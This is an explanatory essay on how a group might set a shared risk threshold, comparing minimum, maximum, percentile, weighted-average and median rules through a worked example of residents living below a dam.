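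In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which decision rule a self-interested person would want before knowing what the group would vote on. The more people who must agree, the less harm she can expect from others' decisions, and unanimity removes that harm completely because she can block any decision that would hurt her. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and these rise steeply near unanimity because each member can hold out for a better deal when everyone's consent is essential.

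Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a sensible person would choose the rule that minimizes the total of two burdens, the harm from other people's decisions and the effort of reaching agreement. That rule usually requires less than full agreement. They also expected people to want a rule closer to unanimity when a decision could seriously harm them. A dam that might kill them is such a case, so the argument supports requiring a high level of agreement on deadly risks, but it doesn't support giving each person a veto.

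Requiring the last few votes can make a large difference even if nobody bargains. Suppose each of 100 members sincerely objects to 1% of proposals, independently of the others. If one objection blocks a proposal, only 37% will pass. If it takes three objections, 92% will.

### Counting all but the most cautious

A group can build this into the threshold by requiring a large share of its members, but not all of them, to accept the risk. If k of n members must accept it, the highest risk that can pass is the (n − k + 1)th-lowest tolerance. When four of the five people below the dam must agree, the threshold is the second-lowest answer, 10 per million. In a large group, requiring 95% agreement sets the threshold at the 5th percentile, the level that 5% of members would find too high. In the illustrative distribution, this is about 0.45 per million whether the group has 10,000 members or a million.

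A percentile rule is therefore much less sensitive to one extreme or mistaken answer. It still overrules some people, such as 500 in a town of 10,000. How many are overruled matters less than who they are. If the 500 are scattered and simply more anxious than their neighbours, the rule may be acceptable to most of them. If they all live directly below the dam, the other 9,500 are voting to put them in danger. Some laws protect sensitive groups, such as people with asthma, for a similar reason.

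No calculation shows that 5% is the right share rather than 1% or 10%. Buchanan and Tullock's approach suggests that members might agree on it unanimously before anyone knows which projects will come up or who will live closest to them. Each person would then have consented to the rule, though perhaps not to every risk it later allows.

### Paying the objectors

The others could also compensate the cautious members enough that they accept the project, so that nobody has to be overruled. In the example with the 15% risk, the person who values the project at 72 would accept it if she received about 10.7 extra units when it succeeded. A risk-neutral member could give up about 5.9 units if it succeeded and still do as well as without the project. It would therefore take at least two risk-neutral members to compensate one cautious person.

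A group of 10,000 will often include someone who won't accept any risk at any price, so payment often won't solve the problem. Paying people for their caution also gives them a reason to exaggerate it, and the group can't easily check whether they have. In the dam example, the official has only the numbers people state.

Compensating victims after a disaster raises another difficulty. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge risks by people's prospects beforehand can't explain why victims of socially beneficial but risky practices are owed compensation. If the risk was justifiable to each person when it was imposed, the victims seem to have no complaint afterwards. Contractualists who want to compensate them need a further principle, and even then compensation can't help the people who died.

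### Who decides what is reasonable?

Buchak's limit to attitudes "within reason" suggests that a group could keep the minimum rule but ignore unreasonable answers. This would exclude many demands for zero risk, but it may not help the five below the dam. Their lowest answer, 1 per million, is at the strict end of the limits TU Delft reports from various fields. It would be odd to call a resident unreasonable for asking for a level of safety that some official standards provide.

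Even an acceptable risk of zero can be hard to dismiss. The neighbours may point out that the objector drives to work, which is more dangerous than living below a well-built dam. She can reply that she chooses to drive and benefits from it, while the dam brings her little. How much risk a person tolerates depends on the benefit, so her two choices may be consistent. The neighbours would have to show that she gives too much weight to the worst case, which they can't do from the one number she gave.

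Whoever decides which answers are reasonable also has great power over the result. If the judge excludes answers below 5 per million, the threshold for the five people rises from 1 to 10. If she excludes answers below 15, it rises to 20. A majority with this power could overrule any cautious minority by calling it unreasonable, and a panel of experts could set nearly any level it liked. The group could limit this power by agreeing on a test of reasonableness before anyone states a number. But if the agreement must be unanimous, the most cautious member can block the test too.

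## Should the most tolerant member decide?

The maximum rule lets a single member commit everyone. In the notation used for the minimum rule, a project with risk p may go ahead if

p ≤ max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

If the most tolerant member decides, one member's approval is enough, however many others refuse. Hardly anyone recommends this for risks that people share, but it happens by default whenever one member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) collects cases of this kind. For example, until the late 1970s, the few governments thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works all kept the secret. Then staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Similarly, one AI developer can release a system that its competitors consider too dangerous.

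A firm can also choose the rule deliberately, by letting any one manager approve a project. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) compares such firms with firms in which every manager must approve. In its example, two managers consider a bet that wins or loses 10 units. Deciding alone, one manager would require at least a 25% chance of winning and the other 58%. A firm with these two managers requires only 11% if one approval is enough and 73% if both must approve, so each firm is more extreme than either manager. The paper gets this result by building a separate utility function for the firm. When one approval is enough, that function combines one manager's mild view of losing with both managers' enthusiasm for winning. If each manager judged the bet as a whole and either could approve it, the firm would accept at 25%, as its bolder manager would.

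### One mistake is enough

A group in which anyone can act alone may take too many risks even if all its members want the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N people can carry out a project alone and wants to do so only if it serves the common good. The project's value doesn't depend on who does it. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the others' errors. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead.

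If the project is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it as good, the probability that somebody proceeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five people and p = 10%, this comes to 41%. With twenty people, it is 88%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic estimate decides the matter, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

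The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all five people rely on the same faulty report, they are right or wrong together, and the probability stays at 10%. Members of most real groups share some information, so the group's risk lies between the two figures.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when anyone can block a project. The table assumes five people, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a project, whether the project is harmful or beneficial.

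| Approval needed | Chance that a harmful project proceeds | Chance that a beneficial project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone | 0.001% | 41% |

Errors of judgement are as strong an objection to letting the most tolerant member act as to letting the most cautious member veto, unless one kind of mistake is worse or one kind of project is more common.

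### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group is no longer expected to carry out too many projects. People who could block a project alone should show the same restraint. One way to follow the principle is to share information before deciding. But people may still disagree afterwards, and if the project is to publish a dangerous discovery, sharing the details may itself cause the harm.

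Each person can also correct her own estimate. Her decision to proceed makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the project, so she should ask how good it is likely to be if she is the most optimistic person in the group. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should proceed if her estimate is above zero. The best cut-off rises to 0.54 if two people can act and to 1 if four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the habit of treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects all agents alike, since rational agents can allow for it.

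People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the risk in the five-person example from 41% to 10%, because only one person's error would matter. A majority vote does much better, but somebody has to choose the voters. Bostrom and colleagues mainly consider a vote among those able to carry out the project. They acknowledge that two out of three such people might approve a project that nearly all of the millions of people it affects reject.

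### Disagreement without error

Correcting one's estimate doesn't help when people agree about the facts but want different levels of risk. The resident who accepts a yearly death risk of 1,000 per million from the dam may know that his neighbours accept far less, but that gives him no reason to think he is mistaken about his own tolerance.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studies this kind of disagreement. His example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. He cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year, which a country with a medium-sized economy could pay alone. Suppose country i wants cooling level xᵢ and the actual level is y. Its loss is λ(y − xᵢ) if the level is too high and (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if it is too low, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on too much cooling.

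If every country can add particles and none can remove them, the level ends up at the highest xᵢ. Weitzman calls the country that wants this level the "dominant free driver", by analogy with the free rider who leaves others to pay for a public good. Every country that wants less cooling gets more than it wants, although no country has made a mistake. If countries could easily undo one another's work, they might fight over the level indefinitely.

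He proposes that countries should need a three-quarters majority to raise the level but only a quarter of the votes to lower it. In his model this is the best rule if too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, a ratio he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the five answers about the dam were ideal levels, the same rule would choose 10 per million. But the model assumes that every country has the same λ, which leaves out differences in how strongly they feel about too much cooling.

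### What bold people do for others

People who take risks that their neighbours refuse sometimes benefit everyone, an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents and visionaries whose contemporaries would have stopped them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, reads the paper's discussion of history as conceding that the record doesn't support conformity.

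Bostrom and colleagues say only that it isn't clear whether conformity would have done more good than harm. They suggest that people may remember bold successes better than bold failures. They also think past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse partly offset their deference. If so, the value of boldness depends on how cautious a group already is, and a group that habitually defers to authority may need more of it.

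A very cautious group may also never find out whether its fears were justified. *‘It’s just a Band-Aid!’*, a study of public engagement with geoengineering, mentions a small test of atmospheric cooling that researchers had planned for June 2021, using balloons over Sweden. They cancelled it after environmentalists, scientists and indigenous communities objected. Whether or not those objections were sound, a group that prevents small experiments has less evidence for settling its larger disagreements.

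These arguments are strong when people choose risks only for themselves. Suppose five climbers have the same tolerances as the five people below the dam. A limit of 1 per million would keep four of them off routes they are willing to climb. The maximum rule would set the limit at 1,000 per million and let all five choose for themselves. If volunteers may accept the risks of testing a new medicine, they can benefit millions of people without exposing them to its dangers.

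The other four have no such choice about the dam, and people have no such choice about an experiment on a whole landscape. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin was free to take risks with his own land, but that can't justify the risk he imposed on everyone else's.

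The line between private and imposed risks isn't always clear. A climber may need a rescue team, and a worker who accepts dangerous conditions may make it harder for colleagues to refuse them. But these effects on others are usually small compared with the risk the person chose, whereas the bold resident below the dam imposes on each neighbour the same risk he takes himself.

### Paying for the risk

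Perhaps the bold resident could impose the risk if he paid for it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to infringe one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. By full compensation he means enough to leave the victim as well off as if nothing had happened, judged by the victim's own preferences.

One of his answers is that such payments divide the gains unfairly. If an act is worth $1,000 to one person and another would accept it for $400, the two could agree on any price in between, but paying only the $400 gives the whole $600 gain to the person who acts. He also points out that someone who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 will spend the month worrying, and will get nothing for the worry if his arm is never broken. A dam owner who pays only after a failure likewise leaves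 many frightened people uncompensated.

Death raises a further difficulty, because nobody can compensate the person who died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick's position implies that people need the victim's consent wherever full compensation is impossible. If this also covered a small chance of death, it would rule out ordinary driving. Nozick found no principled way, within a theory of natural rights, to set the probability below which a risk no longer needs consent. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the proposal that imposing a risk violates a person's rights only if the risk exceeds some threshold. This would avoid a ban on driving, but people who disagree about acceptable risk will also disagree about where to set the threshold.

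Paying everyone exposed to the risk, rather than only the victims, would avoid the problem that people who die can't collect compensation. Suppose each of the other four residents wants €5 a year for every one-in-a-million chance of death above his or her tolerance. A dam with a risk of 1,000 per million exceeds their tolerances by 3,919 in total, so the bold resident would owe them about €19,600 a year. He would build it only if the weaker dam saved him more than that. He would no longer decide alone, and a neighbour who refused at any price would again have a veto. In a large town, working out and paying such sums would cost a great deal, which is why Nozick also considers cheaper schemes.

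Nozick thought that the cautious could owe compensation too. If people forbid an epileptic to drive for their own safety, they should compensate for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. The bold resident would have a weak claim to compensation if the others rejected his dam, since they would all go without it too.

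### One bold member or one cautious member

The maximum rule exposes four of the five residents to at least 20 times the risk they accept, and the most cautious to 1,000 times. Over 40 years, each resident would have a 3.9% chance of dying in a dam failure, compared with 0.2% if the second most tolerant resident set the level. This is minority tyranny, but the minimum rule also lets one person overrule four, so we can't tell which rule is worse by counting the people overruled.

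The size of their losses is more informative. In the earlier example of a project that turns 80 units into either 100 or nothing, the risk-neutral person and the cautious one with the squared risk function disagree about any risk between 10.6% and 20%. If the risk is 12%, the risk-neutral person loses 8 units when the project is blocked, and the cautious one loses about 2.6 when it goes ahead. At 18%, they lose 2 and about 12.8 units respectively. The losses are equal at a risk of about 14%, so the cautious member's veto does more damage than the bold member's power to approve the project below that level, and less above it. The maximum rule allows projects with risks of up to 20%.

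Whether a decision can be reversed also matters. Suppose the five people who each have a 10% chance of misjudging a project reconsider it every year, and their errors are independent from year to year. If everyone must approve, a beneficial project has a 41% chance of being blocked in a given year but only a 7% chance of being blocked three years running. If anyone can act alone, a harmful project has a 79% chance of going ahead within three years, and later reviews can't help if it is irreversible. The contrast is smaller in real life because people rarely judge a project afresh each year, and someone with a settled dislike of risk may veto it every time.

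Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to withhold a benefit. Nozick held that nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing three. On this view, the resident who builds a dangerous dam wrongs his neighbours in a way that the resident who refuses to share in one does not. But a veto can involve force too. If the cautious resident had the police stop her neighbours from climbing, she would be interfering with them and couldn't claim to be only protecting herself.

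### When doing nothing kills

Defenders of bold action can reply that people also die while a group waits. Weitzman imagines countries that face flooding or failing harvests and cannot wait for slow cuts in emissions. For them, too little cooling could be more dangerous than too much. He notes that the world might be better off with the level of cooling the boldest country chooses than with none.

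In the earlier flood example, a strict limit on dam failures kept a dam from being built that would have ended a valley's floods, even though the floods were twenty times as deadly as the dam. If 100,000 people live in the valley, the floods kill ten of them a year on average, and the dam would kill one every two years. A five-year delay results in about 48 more deaths on average. A bold member who built the dam at once would benefit the others.

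The residents don't need the most tolerant member to decide for them, because the dam lowers everyone's total risk of death. Even the most cautious resident has a reason to accept it once she counts the risk from floods. The maximum rule would also let the most tolerant member save money by building a dam with a risk of 1,000 per million, which would kill 100 people a year on average, ten times as many as the floods.

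In Weitzman's model, if each of n members has one vote and a different ideal level, the rule of choosing the highest level is best for the group as a whole only if doing too little is at least n − 1 times as bad as doing too much. That ratio is 4 for five people and 9,999 for a town of 10,000. Choosing the lowest level is best only if doing too much is at least n − 1 times as bad as doing too little.

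## Should the level be a weighted average?

A group that doesn't want its most cautious or its boldest member to decide can average everyone's answers. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding defends a rule of this kind. She criticises two earlier contractualist approaches, one based on mutual constraint and one that judges risks by people's prospects before the outcome is known, because neither accounts for the variety of risk preferences in a population. She argues that some people could reasonably reject the limits these approaches set.

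Her own approach starts with the preferences people have. An official finds the share of the population that holds each risk preference, multiplies each preference by its share and adds up the products. Write r₁, r₂, …, rₘ for the highest ratios of harm to benefit that different people accept, and s₁, s₂, …, sₘ for the shares of people who accept them. The rule permits an activity with expected harm H and expected benefit B only if

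H / B < s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₘrₘ

Since the weights are population shares, every person counts equally.

Suppose a car maker wants to use a cheap fuel tank that saves buyers €10 million in total but sometimes catches fire in a crash. A regulator values the expected harm at €6 million, so the ratio of harm to savings is 0.6. If 30% of people accept a ratio of up to 0.2, 50% up to 0.5 and 20% up to 1, the weighted average limit is 0.51 and the firm may not sell the car. If a metal shield reduces the expected harm to €4 million and costs almost nothing, the ratio falls to 0.4 and the firm may sell the car.

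The most cautious 30% would then face twice the harm they accept for that benefit. Scharding replies that universal consent is too demanding. That may justify overruling somebody, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be the average. The cautious could also raise her own objection against her and claim that they can reasonably reject the average too. A defender of the average could reply that their caution did affect the result. Without the cautious 30%, the average would have been 0.64, and the firm could have sold the car without the shield. A cautious buyer can also choose another car, whereas the people below the dam have no such choice.

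### What an average minimises

Suppose the five answers about the dam (1, 10, 20, 50 and 1,000 per million) are ideal levels rather than ceilings. The group might look for the level x that is closest to everyone's ideal overall. One way is to square each member's distance from x, multiply it by the member's weight wᵢ and add up the results:

L(x) = w₁(x − t₁)² + w₂(x − t₂)² + … + wₙ(x − tₙ)²

The sum is smallest where its slope, 2[w₁(x − t₁) + … + wₙ(x − tₙ)], is zero. Because the weights add up to one, this happens at x = w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ, the weighted average.

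If the group minimizes the sum of the plain distances instead, the best level is the median. Raising the level by one unit moves it one unit further from everyone below it and one unit closer to everyone above it, so the total stops falling once as many people are below the level as above it. Weitzman's model of the free driver gives the same result when too much and too little are equally bad. A group that wants to minimize the largest distance should choose the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers.

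| Level (per million) | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 20 | 1,039 | 961,761 | 980 |
| Mean, 216.2 | 1,568 | 769,289 | 784 |
| Midpoint, 500.5 | 2,421 | 1,173,421 | 499.5 |

Squaring makes a distance of 800 count sixteen times as much as a distance of 200, which is why the boldest resident pulls the mean so far towards his answer. To decide whether he should have that much influence, the group would need to know how fast each member's losses grow as the level moves away from their ideal.

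The driver's net benefit of 40√x − 4x points equals 100 − 4(√x − 5)², so her loss from a limit other than her ideal is four times the squared difference between the square roots of the two risks. Suppose five drivers are like her except that they value saved time differently, which makes their ideal levels the five dam answers. The limit with the highest total benefit is then about 90 per million, found by averaging the square roots of their ideals and squaring the result. Each driver's ceiling in this model is four times her ideal, so this limit would leave three of the five worse off than if they had no road.

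### The choice of scale

An official could ask the five people for a yearly probability of death, its order of magnitude, or the average number of years before such a risk would kill someone, which is a million years for a risk of 1 per million. The averages would imply different risk levels even if each person answered consistently.

| Scale used for averaging | Resulting limit (per million a year) | Members whose tolerance it exceeds |
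|---|---|---|
| Probability | 216 | 4 |
| Square root of the probability | 90 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 25 | 3 |
| Years per death | 4.3 | 1 |

The median is 20 on all four scales, and the minimum and maximum also stay the same, because changing the scale doesn't change the order of the answers. But you have to choose a scale before you can calculate an average, and here that choice changes the limit by a factor of fifty.

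Averaging on the probability scale can produce minority tyranny, since four of the five people reject 216 per million. A larger group doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose 9,999 people in a town accept 10 per million and one person accepts certain death. The mean is about 110 per million, eleven times what nearly everybody accepts. If that person refused all risk instead, the mean would be 9.999 per million, so an extremely cautious person has almost no influence.

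Averaging the logarithms of the answers, which gives the geometric mean, makes very low answers the problem instead of very high ones. The person who accepts certain death raises the geometric mean only from 10 to 10.01, but a single answer of zero makes it zero, which gives each person a veto. These problems arise even when people answer honestly, and those who know that the official will average their answers also have a reason to exaggerate.

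Some people seem to refuse any risk of certain kinds. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) reports that some respondents showed infinite risk aversion for gambles that could cause deaths in a society. One infinite value makes the mean of a group's risk aversions infinite. The study reports medians across participants, which avoid this problem.

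The same study found that 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. An official who averages the attitudes people show in their private choices may therefore set a limit that allows more risk than one who asks what they want for society.

### Averaging attitudes to risk

A group could also average its members' attitudes to risk and then work out a threshold from the result. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proposes a theory of this kind. Economists often measure a person's welfare by the utility function that accounts for his or her choices between lotteries, as John Harsanyi did. Dietrich thinks that this function combines a person's welfare, W, with his or her attitude to risk in welfare, ρ:

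U = (e^(ρW) − 1) / ρ

A negative ρ means that the person dislikes risk in welfare. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to U = W. The formula assumes that a person's attitude to risk is the same at every level of welfare, so someone indifferent between an even chance of 1 or 2 units and a certain 1.4 is also indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 3 and a certain 2.4.

According to Dietrich, Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism implicitly makes society neutral to risk in welfare, which is questionable if, for example, all its members are averse to such risk. His alternative, risk-impartial utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare and evaluates gambles over that total using the average of the members' values of ρ.

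Suppose two people each have a welfare of 80, and a shared project will either raise both to 100 or reduce both to zero. One person has ρ = 0 and accepts a risk of up to 20%. The other has ρ = −0.02 and accepts up to 7.7%. A person with the average attitude, ρ = −0.01, would accept up to 12.9%.

But the theory applies the average to the total, which starts at 160 and becomes either 200 or zero. Because the stakes are twice as large, the limit is 7.7%, the same as the cautious person's. In a group of ten, with five people of each kind, the limit falls to about 0.03%. That group would reject a project with a 5% risk, even though 5% is well within everyone's tolerance.

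The limit falls because the disaster hits everyone at once. If each person took an independent gamble, the limit would be 12.9% for a group of any size. Some extra caution about shared disasters may be sensible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which studies economic growth and existential risk from advanced AI, suggests that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because people can have children who outlive them. But that hardly justifies such a low limit for ten people below a dam, because their deaths wouldn't end humanity. The group could get a limit of 12.9% by applying the average attitude to welfare per head, but that would be a different theory.

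Averaging attitudes can also make a group take more risk than any of its members would. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (2025), which models investors whose risk aversion is random, gives an example in which someone with the average of two investors' risk aversions takes more risk than either when the investment runs for long enough. An average of thresholds always lies between the lowest and the highest, so it can't have either effect.

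To average attitudes, an official also has to measure everyone's welfare on a common scale. Dietrich sets each person's welfare to zero at a reference point, such as the poverty line, and assumes that a small improvement there is worth the same to everyone. He admits that this is "far from innocent", because it treats people as alike at that point. *Fair Utilitarianism* chooses a scale on which a transfer from a rich person to a poor one raises total welfare and a population with more risk-averse people has lower welfare. Economists who choose different scales may get different results for the same people.

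### Who gets how much weight

Equal weights seem fair to the five people below the dam as long as they all face the same danger. Suppose instead that four of them would certainly die if the dam failed, while the boldest lives on a hill and would have a 1% chance of dying. He accepts a yearly death risk of 1,000 per million, so he would accept a dam with a 10% chance of failing each year. If the group averages everyone's limit on the dam's chance of failure with equal weights, the result is about 2% a year, so his safety on the hill makes the dam more dangerous for his neighbours.

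Weights in proportion to exposure correct this. Write eᵢ for the probability that member i dies if the dam fails. A member who accepts a death risk of tᵢ accepts a failure probability of tᵢ/eᵢ, and weighting that answer by eᵢ gives a limit of

(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

This comes to 1,081/4.01, or about 270 per million. At that limit, the man on the hill would face a risk of less than 3 per million, and his four neighbours would face 270. Without him, the limit would be about 20. Even with exposure weights, most of the risk his neighbours face comes from his willingness to accept a risk that he mostly avoids.

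Giving a farmer more weight because the dam will irrigate his fields would count his gain twice, since that gain already makes him tolerate more risk. Wealth is harder to defend as a reason for extra weight when lives are at risk, but it can still affect the calculation when officials value safety by what people will pay for it, because rich people can pay more.

Whoever runs the survey also gives a weight of zero to everybody who isn't asked. *The Economics of p(doom)* predicts that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide whether to take the risks of transformative AI. Their public appearances and careers suggest that they are unusually willing to accept existential risk, and competition may also push them to take it. Humanity as a whole could then behave as if it were much less risk averse than the average or median person. This is a judgement about a small number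 of public figures, and nobody has measured their tolerances. But the argument also works if they have ordinary attitudes and take the risks only because they fear their rivals.

A dam may stand for a century, so it may endanger people who aren't born yet and can't be surveyed. Suppose an official gives the five residents and 45 future ones equal weight. Buchak advises assuming a cautious attitude when people's attitudes are unknown. If the official takes this to mean 10 per million, the average falls from 216 to 31. If she assumes 100 per million, it falls to 112. Leaving future people out ignores their interests, but if she includes them, her guess about their attitudes counts for more than the living residents' answers.

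### Allowing a range of weights

People who can't agree on weights might agree on a range of weights. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) proposes a family of rules for this case, called relative fair aggregation. The rules first rescale each person's utility so that the best feasible outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. They then calculate the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities from each option, using every set of weights in the range, and value the option at the lowest sum.

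The last step protects people who would do badly, because an option gets a low value if some admissible set of weights puts a lot of weight on a person the option leaves badly off. The rule is called relative utilitarianism when only one set of weights is admissible, and when all sets are admissible, an option's value depends only on the person with the lowest rescaled utility.

Kurata and Nakamura derive these rules from several conditions. One is that society should consider a fair coin toss between two outcomes at least as good as one of them. If each outcome favours a different person, the toss gives both people a chance.

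The rules have a surprising connection with risk thresholds. Suppose everyone agrees that the disaster is the worst outcome and the project's success the best. The project with risk p is then worth 1 − p to everybody. Member i is indifferent between the status quo and a project with risk tᵢ, so the status quo is worth 1 − tᵢ to that member. With a single set of weights, the project is at least as good as the status quo if

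1 − p ≥ 1 − (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ)

which means that p can be at most w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ. This is the weighted average rule on the probability scale.

A group that accepts these assumptions therefore has a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean of 216 to the geometric mean of 25. On this scale, the boldest resident gains 800 millionths from a dam with a risk of 200 per million, which is more than the 719 millionths the other four lose in total.

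The limit rises as the range of admissible weights widens. If every member must have a weight of at least 10%, the status quo has its lowest value when the boldest resident has the remaining 60%, and the limit rises to 608 per million. If all weights are admissible, the limit is 1,000 per million, the same as under the maximum rule.

So a rule meant to protect the worst-off lets the most risk-tolerant resident decide. On this scale, anyone who accepts a high risk of disaster has a poor life now compared with what the dam would bring, so this resident counts as the worst-off without it. That makes sense if he has no clean water but much less sense if he simply enjoys gambling, and the rescaled utilities are the same in both cases.

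The rescaling also makes a member's influence depend on which outcomes are feasible. Suppose the dam could also poison the valley. Only the boldest resident thinks this would be worse than drowning, and he thinks it so much worse that the distance between his best and worst outcomes doubles. His gains and losses from the original project now count for half as much, and the limit under equal weights drops from 216 to 129, even if the project being considered carries no risk of poisoning.

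### Money can be shared, but death cannot

In business, a group can sensibly take more risk than any of its members would alone. Robert Wilson explained why in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), which deals with people who make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He used "risk tolerance" for an amount of money rather than a probability. If a person's utility from x euros is −e^(−x/r), this amount is r, and a higher r means that the person minds risk less. Wilson showed that if the members agree on the probabilities and share the payoff efficiently, the group's tolerance is the sum of theirs:

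R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The sum appears because each member bears only part of the risk. A person with risk tolerance r needs about v/(2r) euros in compensation for a small risk with variance v. Someone who takes a share s of the payoff bears a variance of s²v, so a person who takes a tenth of the gamble needs only a hundredth of the compensation. If members' shares are proportional to their tolerances, the group needs v/(2R), where R is the sum of those tolerances. This is less than any member would need to bear the whole risk alone.

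Suppose one partner has a risk tolerance of €10,000 and the other €30,000, and a venture is equally likely to gain €20,000 or lose €10,000. The first partner would pay about €3,550 to avoid taking it on alone, while the second would value taking it on alone at about €1,400. If the first takes a quarter of the payoff and the second takes three quarters, their shares are worth about €560 and €1,690 to them. The total is €2,250, which is also what the whole venture would be worth to one person with a tolerance of €40,000. A person with the partners' average tolerance, €20,000, would turn it down.

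Pratt and Zeckhauser study groups that need unanimous consent to depart from the status quo and must agree on how to divide the payoff. In the example, both partners gain from the deal, so a cautious partner with a veto has no reason to use it, and neither partner has to overrule the other.

*Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) finds a similar sum when people with the same beliefs trade in a market. The sum is exact for the utility function in the example and otherwise an approximation that works best for small risks. The paper also expresses it in terms of relative risk aversion, which measures a person's dislike of risks proportional to income. The market's relative risk aversion is the income-weighted harmonic mean of its members', so the rich count for more because they hold more of what is at risk. For example, suppose one person has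 a relative risk aversion of 1 and another has 9. The market's figure is about 1.1 if the first person has 90% of the income, and 5 if the second does.

The theory has complications even for money. *Collective risk aversion* (2013) shows that when two people share risk efficiently, making one of them more risk-tolerant can make the pair less risk-tolerant at some levels of joint wealth. Disagreement about probabilities also changes the conditions under which a group can act as a syndicate, and *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrects Wilson's main result for this case.

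None of this applies to a shared risk of death. The partners can divide a loss of €10,000 in any proportion they like, but the residents below the dam can't give the most cautious person a smaller share of the risk. Each of them faces the whole risk, and adding more people to the valley doesn't reduce it for anyone. Applying Wilson's sum to their five answers would give a limit of 1,081 per million, which is more than any of them accepts.

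The sum would make sense if the five could divide the danger. Suppose they had to patrol a crumbling wall, and the patrols carried a total death risk of 1,081 per million a year. They could divide the hours so that each person faced exactly the risk he or she accepts, with the boldest taking most of the hours and the most cautious almost none.

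## Is weighted averaging just democratic voting?

Every set of weights favours somebody, so a group that wants to average its members' answers must settle who chooses the weights. A sceptic can argue from this that averaging adds nothing to democracy. If the weights are equal, each person has one say, as in an ordinary vote. If they are unequal, someone has decided that some people deserve more say than others, and those with less say have no reason to accept that decision unless it came from a legitimate procedure. In a democracy that procedure is a vote, so a weighted average either is a vote or depends on one.

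In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, the economists Renault and Trannoy (2003) describe weighted averaging as a voting rule in which each person's answer is a ballot and the result is the weighted average of the ballots. But they present it as an alternative to majority voting that sometimes protects minorities better.

Some taxpayers already vote this way. In the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Saskatchewan, households can choose whether their property taxes go to Catholic or to public schools. The share that Catholic schools receive is an average of the households' choices, weighted by how much tax each household pays.

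### Majority voting and the middle answer

We can test the sceptic's argument by finding the level a majority would choose. Suppose that the five answers about the dam (1, 10, 20, 50 and 1,000 per million) are ideal levels and that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes a level less the further it is above or below their ideal. The median, 20, then beats every other level in a majority vote between the two, according to the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. In a vote between 20 and 50, the three people who want 20 or less choose 20, and in a vote between 20 and 10, the three who want 20 or more choose it.

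The group can also skip the votes, ask for everyone's ideal level and adopt the median. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) explains that nobody can then gain by lying. The resident who wants 50 can't raise the median by writing 1,000, because his answer is already above it. If he writes 5, the median falls to 10, which is further from what he wants.

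The theorem doesn't help if the answers are ceilings and extra safety costs nothing. All five would then vote for the safest dam.

### Who chooses the weights?

The sceptic is right that unequal weights need a prior decision, but so do equal weights. In the Canadian system, a principle of fair taxation may require richer households to pay more, which gives them more say over schools. The principle of "one person, one vote" would give everyone the same say. Renault and Trannoy describe both principles without choosing between them. Majority voting also needs a prior decision about who may vote.

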